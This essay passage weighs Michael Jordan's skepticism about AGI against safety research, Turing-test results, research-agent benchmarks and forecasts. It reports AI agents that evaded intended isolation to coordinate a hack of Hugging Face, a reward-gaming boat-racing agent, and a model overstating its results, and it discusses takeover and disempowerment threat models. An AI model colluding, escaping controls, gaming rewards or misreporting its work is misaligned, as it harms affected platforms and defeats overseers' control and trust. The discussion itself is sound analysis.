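If the headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second study, and the larger third study did not find this drop. In the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the broader claim, but it has little bearing on Jordan's. Participants can rate every danger highly, but a professor who spends an hour on superintelligence has one less hour for medical data. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves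 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of existential risk might shift those resources by increasing hype and investment, which would draw attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. But it accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

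People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risks for this reason. He replied that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet in case they harm the discussion of child labour, and that people worried about either kind of AI risk should want regulation. He is right that the two groups can be allies, but they still have to decide who works on what. Jordan's best answer is that his expertise was in statistics and markets, where he could do more good. That justifies his choice of work but gives other senior researchers no reason to avoid the subject.

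### Many systems and no superintelligence

Jordan thought a whole market could be intelligent, and he wanted to use economics to help design AI systems. Some safety researchers were already using economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) appeared in the same month as Jordan's essay, and Shah put it at the top of the newsletter issue that discussed Jordan. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California.

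AI safety researchers compare an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, with an employment contract, because neither can be written to cover every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race.

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A flat salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should sometimes weaken the reward for what they can measure to protect what they can't. Jordan's complaint about companies that chase clicks is an example of this problem.

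Contracts between people work despite being incomplete because laws and customs fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase in the way, though the contract never mentioned vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need machines that can consult such outside norms, and they admit that their ideas about very powerful AI are more speculative.

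Critch and Krueger, who wrote their report four months after the episode, share Jordan's interest in large systems with many participants. They worry about "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to. They avoid relying on superintelligence to make this case. A virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it, and AI that copied itself quickly enough might overwhelm people in a similar way.

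Critch and Krueger expect that once one person can delegate work to a powerful AI, other people will want a share of the control, and companies will copy the system. Many people would then rely on many AIs, which might not be safe together even if each one obeyed its owner. They point to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which trading algorithms owned by competing firms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They also give a hopeful example, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They don't predict which example the future will resemble, but they think researchers should prepare for the worse one.

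METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart pursued goals they couldn't have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

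A market could also fail people without any agent breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people. Someone can buy a coffee because they have money, and they have money mostly because their work is useful. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose to companies that don't, and wages will stop giving people a say in what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies will also have less reason to listen to citizens.

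Jordan's road market shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the 375 hurried drivers would have paid up to $7.50 each for the 7.5 minutes they saved on the faster road. If the market adds 375 driverless vans whose owners would pay $2 a minute, or up to $15 each, a $10 toll gives the vans the fast road and puts every human driver on the slow one. The time saved is now worth about $5,600 instead of $2,800, so the result has improved by the market's own measure.

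That may be fine if the vans are delivering people's dinners, but it is worse if they mostly carry goods between companies that no longer need human workers or customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why even a perfect market wouldn't fix this. In such a market, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but the wishes of people who start with little carry little weight.

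Jordan can reply that markets need regulation, as he has always said. The city collects $3,750 from the vans and could share it among the drivers. Economic theory supports him, since in an ideal market a society can reach the distribution it wants by changing what people start with. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but they doubt that people could keep control of it once companies and governments no longer depended on them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing that loss of control.

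Jordan could also reject their premise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires machines that can replace people in almost all kinds of work, though not a single superintelligence or a sudden jump in ability. Someone who thinks such machines are centuries away can dismiss it as easily as the older arguments. Critch and Krueger's argument is harder for Jordan to dismiss, because long before a system could do everything people can, it could spread too fast for them to stop it.

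## How have Jordan's claims fared since 2020?

Most of Jordan's possible replies to the safety researchers depend on human-level AI being centuries away. Nobody can check a 500-year forecast after seven years, but there is now good evidence on several of his claims about what machines could and couldn't do.

### Language

Jordan was most confident about language. He said machines might rework old human sentences, but deep understanding was "not going to happen". If he meant that people wouldn't be able to hold open-ended conversations with computers, he was proved wrong within three years, and such conversations are now common. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (May 2026), he partly agreed that language models had solved the old AI problem, "if you define the AI problem narrowly like the Turing test".

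Jordan had done better in his 2019 rejoinder, where he predicted a publicity spectacle over the Turing test, though the announcement came from a university, not a company. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The experiment included 284 participants and 1,023 games.

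| Program | Judges chose it as the human, with a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the program more capable, which is the fakery Jordan had complained about. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right, so a program could do better by hiding what it knew.

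*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment by the same researchers and points out that a perfect imitation of a person should win only half the time. A program that wins 73% of the time fits the judges' idea of a person better than real people do.

Jordan's prediction survives only if "deep understanding" means more than conversation and more than going beyond sentences people have already written. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but the proofs show that the permanent needs vastly more arithmetic as the grid grows.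 Both proofs come with computer-checkable versions. Although they presumably reuse steps that people had written down, as human proofs do, nobody had written down a proof of the full result before.

"Deep understanding" could also mean consciousness, or thinking the way a brain does. Jordan may be right in that sense, but his prediction would then not be about what machines can do. He has since lost interest in the word "understanding" himself. In the May interview, he described software that Amazon used around 2000 to predict supply chain delays. "Who cares," he said of whether it understood logistics, since it made good predictions and people could plan around them. That is a reasonable way to judge software, but by the same standard his 2020 prediction about language no longer matters much.

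A more useful definition would be that a system understands a subject only if it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Jordan's prediction is more accurate under this definition.

### Error bars

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) extends his complaint about missing error bars to language models. He argues that they can sound as if they are weighing evidence because the people who wrote their training text did, and that this impression is partly an illusion.

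Tests by the firm Artificial Analysis give Jordan some support. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting it didn't know. But a few weeks earlier, the firm had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that refused every question would score zero, but the gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

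Jordan and four colleagues had already published a remedy for some scientific uses, called prediction-powered inference. They had tested AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is accurate overall, and scientists have 200 million of its predicted structures, compared with only about 200,000 from experiments. But when Jordan's team used the predictions to study an unusual group of proteins, they got a very narrow range of likely answers that was far from the truth. AlphaFold had probably seen few such proteins in training.

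An example with invented numbers shows how the remedy works. A biologist wants to know what share of a million proteins has some property, and a model predicts that 30% do. The biologist tests 400 randomly chosen proteins in the laboratory. The model had predicted the property in 120 of them, but 144 actually have it, because the model missed 28 and wrongly included 4. The model's figure for the sample is 6 percentage points too low, so the biologist raises the estimate for the whole million from 30% to 36%.

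| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A million predictions | 30% | 29.9–30.1% |
| 400 laboratory tests | 36% | 31.3–40.7% |
| Predictions corrected by the tests | 36% | 33.3–38.7% |

The first interval is tiny and wrong, because more predictions don't remove the model's bias. The third is narrower than the second because the biologist only has to estimate how often the model errs, which varies less than the property itself. Getting the same precision from laboratory tests alone would take about 1,200 tests.

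This works when someone wants an average over many cases and can check a random sample, but it doesn't help a person who asks a chatbot one question and can't check the answer. Some of the most impressive recent results are proofs, which don't need error bars because a computer can verify them.

### The artificial chemist

AI companies are now trying to build a version of Jordan's artificial chemist for their own field. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision,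 up from under 1% in February. That figure is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the change is large.

These are companies measuring themselves, and outside tests have been less favourable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Two did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In an experiment published in October, Epoch asked two slightly older models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and overstated its results.

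A chemical company in the 1930s would have been delighted with an artificial chemist like this, but would still have kept its human chemists. This weakens Jordan's claim that using AI to solve other problems is science fiction. It does less to weaken his claim that engineers shouldn't wait for human-level AI, because people still choose the problems and check much of the work.

Jordan said in May that AI would make mathematicians faster but "won't put them out of business". A case from November fits that, though the mathematicians' job was rather different. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas while they verified, simplified and clarified them.

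### Five hundred years

Two forecasts from November 2026 show how far Jordan now is from people who expect AGI soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" by the same date, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

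Jordan gave no probabilities, but suppose his number meant that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 500 years, with the same chance each year until it arrived. In 2020 he would then have given it about a 1% chance of arriving before 2028.

The recent forecasts could easily be wrong. The AI Futures Project had just sharply shortened its own, and forecasts that change that quickly aren't very reliable. Legg has also spent much of his career trying to build AGI. But someone who gave Legg's estimate a tenth of the weight and Jordan's nine-tenths would still get a chance of about 7%, which is high enough for Russell's argument about preparing for asteroids to apply.

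Jordan's other remarks about timing have a mixed record. The "glimmers" of human-like reasoning that he didn't see in 2020 have since appeared, for example in a new proof of a famous conjecture. He may still be right that the brain will remain a mystery for centuries, but engineers have made this progress without understanding it. In May he said that gradient descent, the method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors, had worked at massive scale "more than we would've ever imagined".

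### Music

UnitedMasters, a music company whose board Jordan sits on, is the closest thing to a test of his music proposal. It had signed 100,000 artists by the time of the episode and over 1.5 million by November 2025, according to his paper, and companies such as Bose and State Farm were using their music. The paper calls this an example of AI creating jobs. But signing up with a music company isn't a job, and the paper gives no figures for what the artists earn, so most of them could be making almost nothing.

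Jordan also notes in the paper that streaming companies have a strong incentive to replace musicians with AI. So far, AI has increased the supply of music much more than it has attracted listeners. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, so most may have come from software rather than people. If that share still applies, people playing AI tracks account for less than half a percent of all streams.

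Deezer's figures mildly support Jordan's view that fans want a connection with an artist. But Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the figures don't show what would happen on a service that promoted AI tracks. They also don't show that human musicians are earning more.

### What Jordan has said since

Jordan has kept his main themes since the episode, but he has changed some of his reasons. In December 2021 he and six co-authors criticized the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outdo people in more and more fields. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) called this vision "both unproductive and dangerous", partly because it tends to concentrate power in "an engineering elite". That danger gets worse as the machines improve, so this objection doesn't depend on AGI being far away. The paper's acknowledgements include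 Andrew Critch and Allan Dafoe, so Jordan's side and the safety researchers were at least talking.

In February 2025, Jordan opened a conference near Paris by attacking Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. HEC Paris quotes him as saying that they wanted to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend "billions and trillions of dollars" turning it into a "super AGI" and save humanity. "This is nonsense!" he said. He objected to the price and the free use of other people's work as well as to the goal.

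His 2025 paper turns the complaint about free use into an economic argument. Search engines also used people's writing without paying, but they sent readers to the writers' websites. A language model answers the question itself, so the writers lose visitors and have less reason to write. According to Schrepel's *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, Jordan made the same point about Wikipedia in a podcast released on 30 November 2026. He also said in the podcast that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know to themselves, for privacy or to stay ahead of competitors.

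The paper is more technical than the essay, and its best example of what economics can add is a contract for testing products. In the May interview, Jordan applied the idea to drugs. In this example, with invented numbers, a trial costs a company $10 million, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and any approved drug earns $1 billion. Submitting a useless drug then brings in $50 million on average, so the company should submit every useless drug it has. The regulator can't stop this by asking which drugs the company believes in, because the company would profit from lying.

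The regulator could instead cap earnings at $200 million. A 5% chance of $200 million is worth $10 million, so useless drugs no longer make a profit on average. A good drug with an 80% chance of passing still makes an average of $150 million after the cost of the trial. The regulator could also offer a stricter test, which a useless drug has only a 1% chance of passing, with a cap of $1 billion. Companies would choose it only for drugs they were confident in, so their choice would reveal what they know.

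In both contracts, a useless drug returns at most the company's stake on average. Statisticians call a measure of evidence with this property an e-value. Jordan and three colleagues proved that contracts of this kind are safe from gaming if and only if one can write their payoffs as e-values. This useful result would apply however clever the company was. But it assumes that nobody can tamper with the trial, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke the rules of their test.

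Jordan discussed superintelligence at more length in the May interview than he had with Fridman. He called AGI "a PR term" and said that AI which recursively improves itself "just feels like a metaphor". He gave no date for either. His main objection was now that such talk demoralises people in their twenties, who hear that the technology will either kill everyone or leave them nothing to do. He said of the idea that people could fuse artificial brains into something far more powerful, "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it." This is a stranger position than the one he took in 2020, because if the idea is true, young people need to know about it more than anyone, however demoralising it is.

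He had also softened some of his views. In 2020 he wanted AI to develop principles that would let people know what they were doing, but now he said "I don't think it's bad to build systems you don't understand", as long as people can predict how they behave and build safeguards around them. For example, a bank that uses an opaque model to refuse a loan could show the applicant 50 similar people and which of them got loans. He said he was "bullish about AI" if it helped people make better decisions, and that he worried more about the relationship between labour and capital than about AI "deciding to take over".

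In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in Libération on 4 October, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan whether the alarm over the Hugging Face hack was just "fear marketing" or a sign of something new in the models. "Both, but above all, these are bad engineering practices," Jordan replied. He said OpenAI had been letting its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging them, which doesn't fit well with InfoQ's account that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. He is surely right that it was bad engineering, but many of the accidents that safety researchers worry about are also the result of bad engineering. He also predicted that "there will be other episodes".

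In the same interview, Jordan also rejected Geoffrey Hinton's argument for superintelligence. As Jordan described it, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learned. Jordan said that none of these steps was credible. The first is doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it, since a machine could be worth copying even if it worked nothing like a brain. The copying step is hard to dispute, because companies already run many copies of a model at once, and about 700 agents worked together in the July hack. Whether this leads to superintelligence is an open question, but Jordan didn't explain why it couldn't.

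Jordan dismissed the AI companies' calls to slow down as "theater". He also predicted that customers would move to Chinese models that they can run themselves, which might cause OpenAI and Anthropic to collapse. That prediction should be testable within a few years.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan share Jordan's interest in institutions but not his doubts about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which would explain how it can prove famous theorems and still fall short of Epoch's standard for its staff. They also take seriously the possibility of AI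 automating AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. Jordan could accept nearly all of this without changing the markets he has proposed, but he would have to stop calling the rest science fiction.
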